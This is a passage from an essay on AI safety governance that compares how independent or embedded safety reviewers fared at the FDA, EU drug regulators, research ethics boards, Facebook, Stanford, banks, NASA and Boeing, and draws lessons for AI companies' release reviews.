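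Both bodies usually follow PRAC, and they must explain their scientific reasons in writing when they don't. The FDA's safety staff had no guarantee of an explanation when their analyses fell into the "black hole." A duty to give reasons is much weaker than a veto, but it makes recommendations harder to ignore.

PRAC and the approving committee disagreed about strontium ranelate, an osteoporosis drug. In January 2014, PRAC recommended suspending it because of heart risks. The approving committee broadly accepted PRAC's view of those risks, but the following month it chose to keep the drug available to patients who had no other suitable treatment. The two committees differed mainly on how much weight to give the drug's benefit.

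In another case, national regulators overruled PRAC and later reversed their decision. In 2018, PRAC recommended suspending hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that hospitals give to patients who have lost blood, because it could injure the kidneys and increase deaths among the critically ill. The regulators at first agreed. The European Commission then asked for another look at the medical need, and although PRAC repeated its advice, the regulators kept the fluid on sale with restrictions. By 2022, a study had found that hospitals were still giving it to patients who should not have received it. PRAC again recommended suspension, and the regulators accepted.

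These cases show that PRAC can maintain an unwelcome finding under pressure. They don't show that European patients are safer than American ones, because the two systems also differ in their laws, health records and approved drugs. The European Commission was evidently satisfied with the arrangement. Its 2023 proposal to reform drug law would abolish most of the medicines agency's other scientific committees but keep PRAC separate from the committee that approves drugs.

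EU law also requires some separation inside drug companies. Each company that sells medicines in the EU must always have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who lives and works in the EU and is responsible for the company's safety monitoring system. Regulators must know who this person is, and their guidance says the person needs enough authority to influence the system's quality. The company still hires and pays this person, who has no general veto over sales. But it can't abolish the post after a disagreement, whereas an AI company can abolish most of its safety roles.

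### Approvals just before a deadline

Time pressure can distort reviewers' decisions no matter where they work in an organization. The FDA aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency is not legally required to meet these goals, which it negotiates with the industry whose fees help pay its reviewers. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

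In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before the deadline were up to five times as likely to leave the market for safety reasons or need a serious new warning. They included Vioxx, Bextra, Rezulin and Baycol, all of which their makers later withdrew.

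The more likely explanation seems to be that reviewers who were running out of time approved some drugs they would otherwise have studied further. Hard cases could also pile up at the deadline because they take longer to review, but then the drugs that missed the deadline should have been at least as troublesome, and they were not.

FDA staff disputed the result in the same journal. They argued that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the pattern was no longer statistically significant after corrections. Carpenter and colleagues revised their data and stood by the conclusion. Few drugs leave the market for safety reasons, so reclassifying a handful can change the estimate a lot. The size of the effect is doubtful, though the direction is plausible.

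Carpenter and colleagues recommended relying more on staffing and less on deadlines, according to Psychiatric Times. The FDA has since moved toward even faster decisions for some products. In June 2025, it announced a voucher program in which it promises selected companies a decision within one to two months.

### Whether harm can be judged apart from benefit

Many people who accepted the criticism of the FDA still opposed an independent safety office. At the March 2005 hearing, Kweder asked the Senate HELP Committee to imagine a drug that sometimes causes liver failure. The risk would be unacceptable if the drug treated tension headaches, which go away on their own, but might be well worth taking if it saved many stroke patients' lives. An office that looked only at the liver failures could not tell the two cases apart. Senator Michael Enzi, who chaired the committee, called separating safety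 from effectiveness "the wrong direction to go," and the Institute of Medicine agreed that risk and benefit "cannot be considered in isolation of one another."

This is a strong argument against giving a safety office sole power to withdraw drugs, but a weaker one against letting it reach and publish its own findings. How often a drug causes liver failure doesn't depend on how many strokes it prevents. The approving office had to consider Vioxx's benefits when deciding what to do about the drug, but not when deciding whether to let Graham report how many heart attacks it caused.

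The two questions are harder to separate in practice. How much evidence is needed to report a danger depends partly on what patients would lose if the report proved wrong. PRAC handles this by considering a drug's benefits while concentrating on its risks. The Institute of Medicine's plan for joint authority would have worked similarly, but with the risk that the offices would disagree and deadlock.

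### Where AI models differ from drugs

The FDA's drug safety office and the office that approved drugs were both outside the company that sold Vioxx. The closest counterpart to the approving office would be an independent body that could refuse to permit an AI release, but AI companies mostly make that decision themselves. The officials who resisted Graham had a past decision to defend, but they earned nothing from sales of the drug. An AI executive may have a past decision to defend and also earn money from the product, so an advisory safety team inside an AI company could easily fare worse than the FDA's did.

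Pharmacovigilance also relies on evidence from injuries. It works best when a harm is fairly common and investigators can compare users with similar people who did not take the drug. The same approach could suit some AI harms, such as bad medical advice, and AI companies have better records of use than drug regulators do. It is a poor way to learn whether a model can help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, because attackers, unlike side effects, adapt to safeguards, and the first clear case could be the disaster that the review was meant to prevent.

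AI models also change much faster than drugs. Graham's study took nearly three years, and in that time an AI company would probably have replaced its model several times. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it within hours, far quicker than recalling pills from pharmacies, but it can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download.

The case for weighing a drug's harms and benefits together applies only partly to AI models. A reviewer who ignored Claude Mythos Preview's value to security teams would have judged the model badly. But a patient who takes a risky drug usually stands to benefit from it, and can refuse it. The people harmed by a cyberattack may never have used the model that made it possible, and nobody will have asked them whether the benefits to its users were worth the risk.

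## Research ethics committees

For most medical research in the United States, the law requires a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) to approve an experiment before researchers enroll anyone. IRBs have had the power to stop a project outright for about 50 years, a power few safety reviewers at AI companies have. Their record offers some evidence of how well a veto works when the reviewers belong to the organization they review or depend on it for business.

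Congress required the boards in the National Research Act of 1974, in response to the Tuskegee syphilis study. Starting in 1932, the US Public Health Service had followed hundreds of Black men, some of whom had syphilis. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the infected men did not get it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Today the rules cover research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or certain other agencies fund, and research on products that the FDA regulates, whoever pays for it. A company that spends its own money to study anything else is usually exempt.

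GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) describes boards of at least five members from varied backgrounds, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. If a study poses more than minimal risk, a majority of the members must meet to discuss it. They can approve it, require changes or reject it, and they must review it again at least once a year. They check that the researchers have minimized the risks, will choose participants fairly and will tell them enough to decide whether to take part. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

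An institution's officials can block a study that its ethics committee has approved, but they can't approve one that the committee has rejected. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive can release a model against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

Most boards are only partly separate from the researchers. Of about 2,300 active boards in 2021, 56% were at universities, where the members are largely unpaid faculty who judge their colleagues' work. Only 2% were independent boards, which charge for reviews and have no other link to the research. But independent boards reviewed 48% of studies of investigational drugs that year, up from 25% in 2012, though pandemic restrictions at universities may have inflated the 2021 figure. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled 92% of the independent boards' reviews of these studies, or about 44% of the total.

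A university board therefore has some of the strengths and weaknesses of embedded review. An independent board has its own reporting line, but the company seeking approval usually chooses and pays it, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

### Members with a stake in the study

The rule against conflicts of interest works only if members disclose their conflicts. Campbell and colleagues surveyed board members at 100 academic institutions for *Financial relationships between institutional review board members and industry* (2006). They found that 36% had at least one financial relationship with industry in the past year, such as consulting or paid speaking. In that year, 78 members had seen a study come before their board from a company they had ties to, or from its competitor. Of these, 23% said they never disclosed the relationship to a board official. Among the 62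 who could vote, 35% had voted on such a study at least occasionally, including 19% who always did.

Those percentages make the problem look bigger than it was. About 22 people, or roughly 4% of respondents, voted despite a conflict of interest, and one vote rarely decides a case. Most respondents also thought colleagues with industry experience were useful when judging industry studies, which is plausible, since those colleagues know how companies run trials. Still, the members who voted with a conflict broke a clear rule and admitted it in a survey.

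In a later survey, every committee chair who had dealt with a recent conflict reported that no conflicted member had ever voted, according to the Harvard Gazette (2009). The two surveys asked different people in different years, but the simplest explanation for the discrepancy is that the chairs didn't know about conflicts that members hadn't disclosed. An AI company that asks its safety reviewers to step aside when they have a stake in a launch would have the same problem, unless it already knows what stake each reviewer holds. One of the 11 organizations that GAO interviewed checks its physicians against a public register of payments from drug and device companies.

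Members' behavior improved over the following decade. In Campbell's 2014 follow-up survey, 20% of conflicted members did not always disclose their conflicts, down from more than 40%. But 25% had voted despite the rule against it, four decades after boards became mandatory.

Reviewers can also have conflicts of interest that are not financial. *Members of the Same Club*, based on interviews with 46 chairs, administrators and members, describes reviewers who may want to help a researcher or may be competing with one. Being close to the work can bias a reviewer for or against it, and a disclosure form is unlikely to list a friendship or a grudge.

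### Shopping for approval

Researchers who can choose their board can look for a lenient one. GAO investigators tested how easy this was in 2008, and Kutz (2009) described the test to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device for women recovering from surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of products with significant risk. They sent the plan to three independent boards.

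Two of the boards sent back so many questions that the investigators gave up. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. A member of the other called the plan "the riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." The third board asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, then approved the plan 7–0 and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe." The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had cleared the device, and the board did not check this in the FDA's public database.

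The investigators also set up a fake board, with a mailbox as its office and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" Five real companies inquired, and a sixth submitted a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. Because that trial used private money and no FDA-regulated product, the board could have legally approved it. HHS had accepted the board's registration. Three HHS employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 related applications a month and did not check whether the information was true.

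Coast, a board in Colorado, approved the device. American Medical News (2009) quotes Kutz calling its review "pretty much a rubber stamp." According to Medical Device Daily, Coast replied that it was the victim of a fraud, that no real sponsor had ever deceived it in this way, and that no patient in a trial it reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. Reviewers can reasonably assume that most applicants are honest, and the other two boards also missed the forged license. They still rejected the plan because they read it carefully.

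One approval out of three is weak evidence of how often boards make this mistake, especially since the investigators picked boards that asked for less paperwork at the start and did not test any university boards. The experiment does show that one lenient board is enough to get a bad study approved, and a sponsor who knows which board is lenient needs to try only that one. A sponsor who doesn't know can try several. If each board had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a certain bad study, independently of the others, the sponsor would have a 27% chance of getting at least one approval from three boards and a 41% chance from five.

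In 2002, the FDA considered requiring sponsors to tell each ethics board about earlier reviews of the same study. It dropped the idea in 2006 because it found little evidence that sponsors often shopped around for a favorable board. That was probably a mistake, since the rule would have added little work and such shopping is hard to detect without it. A similar rule for AI developers would require them to disclose every outside evaluator they approached about a model, including those whose reports they didn't use.

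As a result of its error, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, and it was closing down within about a month of the hearing (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*). Clients don't seem to have penalized it before then. It had approved trials for major drug companies and advertised the speed of its reviews.

Defenders of independent boards say the boards have well-trained staff and enough money to pay members and meet several times a week. Some of the boards GAO interviewed also forbid members to own shares in the company, keep sales staff out of meetings, and do not let investors see the studies under review. Universities also have a conflict of interest, because they want the research grants. Four of the five university, hospital and similar boards in GAO's sample do not let officials who raise research money serve as members.

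These are sensible precautions, although some of GAO's experts said there was no evidence that they lead to more ethical decisions. From 2010 to 2021, 7% of the FDA's inspections of independent boards found problems serious enough for official action, compared with 4% for all boards. But the most common serious failings were poor minutes and missing written procedures, so the difference may have little to do with how well the boards judged risk.

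### The cost of delay

Boards can also do harm by being slow or too strict. A 2019 RAND study found that university boards took an average of 44 days to approve a study that needed a full meeting. In GAO's small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. The gap is partly because university members have other jobs and many universities add a separate scientific review.

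Silberman and Kahn (2011) explain in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* that many researchers support the boards but object to burdens that give participants no extra protection. These burdens can be large. If a trial leads to a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, each week of delay in getting the result leads to about 19 more deaths. Boards get little blame for such deaths, so they have the same reason as other reviewers to be too cautious.

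The officials who oversee the boards can make this caution worse. In a project led by Johns Hopkins University, hospitals in Michigan used a short checklist when inserting catheters, and bloodstream infections in intensive care fell by about two-thirds. The university's board had decided that the project didn't need a full review. In 2007, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) ruled that it did, because the hospitals were collecting data on the results. They could have used the same checklist without any review if they had not tried to learn whether it worked. The researchers stopped collecting data, and OHRP reversed itself early the next year after a public outcry.

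Boards also disagree about how risky a study is. In 2006, Green and colleagues described taking one low-risk study of medical records and surveys to 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One site exempted it from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The process took 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* reports a similar spread for a trial of online surgery lessons at seven medical schools, with two exemptions, four quick reviews and one full review.

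Boards do not always disagree this much. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports that 14 hospitals approved the same project without revisions, though one relied on another board's approval. Supporters of local review argue that boards may have good reason to differ because each knows its own researchers and patients. That could explain some extra questions from one clinic, but it does not as easily explain how the same survey could need no review at one clinic and be considered too dangerous at another.

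The topics that boards discuss may matter more than how long their reviews take. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews at 10 large medical institutions. Boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews. In half of the reviews, they did not compare the proposed study's risks with its benefits, and in 21% of the reviews of riskier studies, they did not discuss ways to reduce the risk. Boards may have skipped some of these topics because they seemed too obvious to discuss. But they may also focus on consent forms because a missing sentence is easy to find and fix, and an inspector can check that the board found it. AI reviewers whose work consists of checking a safety case against a template could also drift toward correcting the document and away from discussing the risks.

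The government has responded to delay mainly by requiring fewer reviews. Since 2020, most federally funded studies spanning several US institutions have had to use a single board. This prevents a repeat of the 43 reviews, but it also removes the chance that a second board will notice what the first one missed. In the 2009 test, a sponsor could have begun with Coast's approval alone. Distance is also a problem. In GAO's sample, four of the five boards attached to institutions also reviewed studies elsewhere, and those four visited sites at home but made no routine visits to the outside ones.

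### Whether the boards protect anyone

Nobody has shown how much protection the boards provide. In 2011, Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 empirical studies of US boards. The studies gave a fair amount of information on who sits on boards, how long reviews take and how decisions vary, but none established whether review made participants safer. GAO found the same gap 12 years later, and neither OHRP nor the FDA had tried to fill it.

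Measuring a board's effect is difficult because the board is only one of several safeguards. A trial may go well because the researcher was careful, and even a perfect review might not have prevented a volunteer's death. Boards may also deter researchers from submitting bad studies, much as a risk manager can improve a trader's proposals without refusing any. That effect could be large, but it leaves no record.

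Even a famous failure can be hard to classify. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 US sites gave premature infants either a higher or a lower level of oxygen, both within the accepted guidelines. The lower level reduced a blinding eye disease, but more of the infants who received it died. In 2013, OHRP decided that the consent forms approved by the board at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had left out reasonably foreseeable risks. It then suspended enforcement while it wrote guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" meant, which it was still finishing in January 2023. Meanwhile, pediatricians had changed their guidelines in response to the trial, presumably saving other infants. The board may therefore have approved a bad consent form for a worthwhile study.

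Inspections don't establish whether boards work either. Each year the FDA inspected about 13% of the organizations that run boards, while OHRP averaged seven inspections, covering fewer than 1% of the boards it oversees. The FDA later found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least every five years, according to GAO. OHRP reported in December 2025 that staff cuts had slowed its own improvements. The two agencies had also met to discuss how to measure whether boards work, but HHS had not adopted any new method.

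One proposed option is to send boards mock studies with known ethical flaws and see which flaws they catch. The 2009 investigation was a crude version of this, and it produced clearer evidence about three boards than years of inspections had. AI companies could test their safety reviewers the same way by planting a misleading test result or a missing safeguard in a release file. They could also submit a harmless model with an alarming but irrelevant result, to measure how often reviewers hold a release unnecessarily. The reviewers would need to know in general that such tests happen, and someone other than the product team should run them.

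### Facebook's review of its own research

The federal rules did not cover most research at internet companies, and the public noticed this in 2014 because of a Facebook experiment. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, to test whether moods spread online. The effects were tiny. Users had agreed to Facebook's general terms but did not know about the experiment. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

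That October, after months of criticism, Facebook announced clearer guidelines, training, and a review panel of senior researchers and staff from its engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. In 2016, two employees, Jackman and Kanerva, described how the process worked. A manager who knew the subject looked at each proposal first and sent the more sensitive ones to the wider group. The reviewers considered the likely benefits, the possible harms, and whether the research fit what users would expect.

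Facebook's review process used the questions that an ethics board asks but lacked a board's independence. The reviewers were Facebook employees, no law protected their decisions, and the company could change the process whenever it liked. Facebook didn't publish how many proposals the group rejected or changed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the reviews had any effect. The group probably caught some careless studies, since specialists in privacy and law will see things that a data scientist misses.

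Facebook's process also covered research but not the product, so the company could still change every user's feed for commercial reasons without calling it an experiment. As with the Michigan checklist, the extra scrutiny applied to the people who wanted to measure an effect. If an AI company reviews studies of a model's risks more strictly than it reviews the model's release, its staff will have a reason to avoid running the studies.

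### Stanford's review before funding

Researchers at Stanford University tried to fix a different limitation, which is that federal rules tell the boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Most of the serious risks from AI are effects of this kind. A board can ask whether a study of facial recognition treats its volunteers fairly, but not whether the finished system would help a government track dissidents.

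The Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues described in 2021, gave researchers a reason to take part by withholding grant money until the review was complete. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI first chose which proposals it wanted to support based on merit. Applicants then had to describe the risks their work posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of faculty from several fields read these statements and could ask for changes.

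The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, 35 of them for small seed grants. It sent 10 of those 35 back for further discussion. Common concerns included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data, and harmful uses of the technology. The panel eventually cleared every proposal. In a survey of the researchers, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

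Those results are encouraging but limited. The survey's margins of error imply about 26 respondents, and the true share who changed their designs could be from 37% to 77%. Respondents might also have wanted to sound cooperative to a panel that would judge their next proposal. The evaluation had no comparison group and did not test whether the finished projects did less harm. Stanford has since extended the review to other grant programs, which suggests that researchers and funders found it tolerable but is not evidence that it works.

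Stanford's panel cleared everything, which could mean it was a rubber stamp, but it at least asked for changes, and most of the researchers who replied reported making some. The timing probably helped, because the researchers had not yet spent the money or built anything, so their plans were still easy to change. A safety reviewer who first sees an AI model a week before launch is asking the company to risk an investment it has already made. An AI company could follow Stanford's method most closely by withholding computing time for a large training run until the team has written a risk plan and people outside the team have accepted it. Reviewers would then know less about the model than they would after testing it, so the company would still need a second review before release.

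## Risk officers in banks, safety engineers in spaceflight and aviation

Nobody has measured whether ethics committees make research safer, partly because almost every institution that needs one has one. Banks are easier to study because they gave their risk officers very different rank and pay before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and the crisis then hit all the banks at once. Researchers can therefore compare how a bank organized its risk review with how much it later lost. Spaceflight and aviation have too few accidents for such statistics, but investigators have described in detail how safety reviewers lost influence before some of those accidents.

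### Risk officers and bank losses

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of the strength of risk management at 72 US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the six items in the index concern the chief risk officer, and two concern the board committee that oversees risk.

| Item in the index | Average, 1995–2010 |
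|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 81% of yearly observations |
| The officer is an executive of the company | 40% |
| The officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 21% |
| The officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31% |
| At least one independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 31% |
| The committee meets more often than the average bank's | 44% |

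Banks have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives. When a risk officer was outside that group, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed the officer earned slightly less than the fifth executive. This probably overstates those officers' pay, which would make any benefit of a powerful risk officer harder to detect.

The index does not cover the risk officer's reporting line. High rank and pay suggest that an officer can stand up to traders, but the chief executive may still control that pay. The index therefore measures a reviewer's standing better than it measures separation.

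The main measure of risk was a bank's average share price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 13 days). The average across banks was 4.7%. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index would have had a fall of roughly 4.1% to 4.4%, depending on the statistical method. In the crisis years, banks that had scored higher in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns. An initial comparison also showed them holding fewer risky mortgage securities, but that difference disappeared after a fuller adjustment for bank size.

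A strong risk function did not seem to cost banks much in missed opportunities. Across the whole period, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with profits relative to assets about 16% above average. In normal years, share returns were no better or worse at high-scoring banks. If their risk officers were blocking a lot of good business, profits or returns should have been lower, though a bank that was badly run in other ways could have both weak risk officers and weak profits.

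When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the items, the risk officer's relative pay accounted for most of the link with crisis profits. The board committee's experience and activity accounted for most of the link with bad loans, share returns and how far shares fell on their worst days. This fits the theory that reviewers need someone with authority who will listen to them. But when they compared each bank only with itself in other years, neither part predicted risk on its own, so the split is tentative.

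Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whether a bank's share returns were related to whom its risk officer reported to. Across 372 banks, they found that having the risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference to returns. For 85 mostly larger banks, they could also tell from annual reports whether the risk officer reported to the board of directors or to the chief executive. Shares in these 85 banks lost an average of 26% from July 2007 to December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other features, they estimated that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did 24 percentage points better than the rest, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did 28 points worse.

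These effects are huge, but they come from very few banks. Seven risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks in either group could have produced much of the gap. The result held under several other measures of performance, but those tests used the same few banks. This is better evidence than an anecdote, but it isn't enough to expect that changing a reporting line would save a bank a quarter of its value.

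The same study found that banks with a risk committee had worse returns, unless the committee met often. The estimates imply that a committee had to meet more than six times a year to offset this, while the average committee met about four times. This may be because banks set up committees when they already had problems, or because a committee that rarely meets gives everyone else an excuse to stop worrying.

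Banks whose boards had more finance experience did no better in the crisis, and by some estimates did worse. Ellul and Yerramilli counted such experience as a strength, but they looked only at experience on the risk committee. Directors from finance may understand a risk officer's warning well and also be more comfortable with the risk.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied lenders that planned to sell their mortgages to investors and so had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay. They found that stronger risk departments partly offset this problem. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, Keys and colleagues measured a risk manager's power by that person's share of the pay of the five best-paid executives, and lenders with powerful risk managers had fewer defaults. But elsewhere Ellul and Yerramilli describe a similar measure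 in the 2009 paper as capturing the power of the chief financial officer, so the link to risk managers in particular is uncertain.

Most banks didn't treat risk management as a source of power. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's early draft *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis* (2010) cites a 2009 survey of 500 senior managers involved in risk management at leading banks. Of these, 76% felt that others still looked down on risk management as a support function. The draft also mentions Warren Buffett's opposing view that the chief executive of a large financial company should be its chief risk officer. That would make one person clearly responsible, but it only works if the chief executive is willing to give up profits that competitors are making.

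### Whether cautious banks appoint strong risk officers

A bank with cautious leaders might both avoid bad loans and appoint a powerful risk officer. The officer would then appear to protect the bank while adding nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this possibility in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks that did badly in that crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. A lasting company culture would explain this better than learning from losses would.

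The bias could also run the other way. Banks with large derivatives businesses, or with chief executives whose pay rewarded volatile share prices, tended to have stronger risk functions. If risky banks hire powerful risk officers because they need them, a simple comparison will make those officers look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with both problems. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a permanent culture, and still found a link between the index and lower risk. This comparison doesn't remove the effect of a change in attitude, as when a frightened board cuts risky investments and promotes the risk officer in the same year. To address that, they estimated each bank's later score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, since one bank's change in attitude can't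 explain what the others did. Higher estimated scores were also linked to lower risk.

The test assumes that the other banks' changes have no other connection to a bank's later risk. This may not hold, because banks of similar size may also have entered the same new businesses after Congress loosened the rules in 1999. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in risk appetite can't explain the whole result. Aebi and colleagues had no comparable test. They measured reporting lines in 2006, before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines, but a bank's caution could have affected both.

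Strong risk officers probably reduce losses somewhat. But none of the studies is an experiment, and the finding most relevant to separation depends on the reporting lines of only 13 risk officers.

### The London Whale

A bank can have all the right risk oversight posts and still undermine its own review. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. Traders in the London branch of its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built positions so large that rivals called one trader the London Whale. JPMorgan had a chief risk officer, risk staff within the investment office, and a separate group that approved risk models.

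The bank limited the traders partly through value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on the kind of bad day that occurs about once in 20 days. In mid-January, the growing portfolio pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. On January 30, the investment office switched to a new model. The office's value at risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not sold anything to reduce it, and they kept buying. A Senate subcommittee later found that the portfolio had tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

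In April, JPMorgan reported an average value at risk of $67 million for the investment office in that quarter. In May, it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

The new model, developed by someone who worked with the traders, was full of mistakes. Staff copied numbers by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. According to JPMorgan's own inquiry, that error probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. The inquiry also found some evidence that the group checking the model had hurried because the investment office wanted quick approval.

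It is harder to say whether the traders set out to cheat. Work on the new model had begun in 2011, before the January breach, and many people at the bank sincerely believed that the old one overstated the risk. But people can game a limit without planning to, because those who find it inconvenient will look harder for faults in a measure that gives a high number than in one that gives a low number.

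There were other warnings besides value at risk. ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*, summarizing the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the Senate report, reports that another risk measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion in February 2012. That was very close to the eventual loss, but a key risk manager dismissed the projection as "garbage." The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012.

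The risk staff were in a weak position to object. Some of them told the bank's inquiry that they did not feel independent enough to challenge the investment office. The office's new chief risk officer started in early 2012 and was still learning the job while the traders built their positions, and its risk committee rarely met.

AI companies also revise their tests and thresholds, often for good reasons. The London Whale case suggests two easy precautions. The advocates of a release should not choose the replacement for a test that is blocking it, and the company should run the old and new tests side by side for a while. If JPMorgan's directors had seen both figures in February, they would at least have asked why one was twice the other.

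### Doubts about the three lines model

JPMorgan's losses were one of several scandals that led critics to question the three lines model. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had given banks a false sense of security. It found that banks had blurred responsibilities between the lines, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money.

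Howard Davies, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, and Maria Zhivitskaya took up these criticisms in a 2018 article that asked whether the model was a robust framework or "just lines in the sand." One concern was that groups with overlapping duties may each rely on the others. A trader may take more risk, expecting the risk department to object if it matters. The risk department may approve, expecting internal audit to check, and internal audit may assume that two sets of experts have already looked.

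The benefit of extra reviewers can disappear if each one becomes less careful. If a single careful reviewer misses 20% of serious problems, three equally careful and independent reviewers would together miss only 0.8%. If each relaxes and misses 60%, the three together miss about 22%, slightly more than the single careful reviewer. Real reviewers are also rarely independent, because they tend to work from the same data.

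This criticism is about how banks used the model, and a bank could address it by giving each line a distinct task and more authority. It is hard to tell how often that works. Regulators pressed almost every large bank to adopt some version of the three lines, so there is no obvious group of similar banks without the model to compare them with.

### Columbia and the shuttle program's safety staff

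The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, and all seven astronauts died. During launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers assessing the damage asked for images of the wing in orbit. Managers turned the requests down, partly because they already regarded foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Foam had come off on most earlier flights with good photographs, and the shuttles had always returned safely.

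The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. The shuttle program's managers were responsible for cost and schedule and could also waive technical requirements. Safety offices got much of their money from the program they were supposed to check. Safety staff attended the key meetings about the foam strike but did not press the engineers' concerns. The board also observed that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

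A presidential commission had found much the same weakness after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, and described a "silent safety program." NASA responded by creating a safety office at its headquarters. That office had little control over safety staff elsewhere in the agency, and in 2003 the next board found that those staff again depended on the shuttle program.

The Columbia board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Its reviewers could then refuse a waiver without depending on the program for their budget or reporting to its managers.

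NASA set up a version of this authority by early 2005. Its chief engineer gave selected engineers, called technical warrant holders, power over the standards in their specialties. In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA replaced the warrant holders with a system that runs through the engineering departments of its field centers. Safety and astronaut health have their own parallel lines of authority. Program managers still can't waive technical requirements on their own, and NASA pays for the reviewers' core work outside program budgets. The change gave the authority to people who knew the hardware better, but it also moved that authority closer to the program's daily work and further from the board's original design.

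The new arrangement faced a public test before a shuttle launch in July 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying until engineers had fixed another source of loose foam. Griffin overruled them, and they accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well. The reviewers could not veto the launch, but they put their objection on record and Griffin had to explain publicly why the flight should go ahead, which is much more than the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing got.

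In August 2024, after thruster failures and helium leaks on Boeing's Starliner capsule, NASA decided to bring it back from the space station without its two astronauts, although Boeing considered it safe to carry them. NASA's administrator cited Challenger and Columbia in explaining the decision. Starliner landed safely, but that doesn't prove NASA was too cautious, because a capsule with a 5% chance of disaster would also land safely 95% of the time.

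### How Boeing's employees certify its aircraft

NASA both operated the shuttle and reviewed its own safety. Commercial aircraft have an outside reviewer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify that a design meets safety rules. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorizes people in the industry to make many of the findings on its behalf.

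Some Boeing employees review drawings, witness tests and sign findings for the FAA, while Boeing pays them. For a long time, the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Since 2009, Boeing has held an authorization for a whole unit of them. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and supervises the unit. Around the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff. The unit's members are embedded reviewers, but they also have a legal duty to a regulator outside the company.

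Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and FAA officials key to the certification did not fully understand the change.

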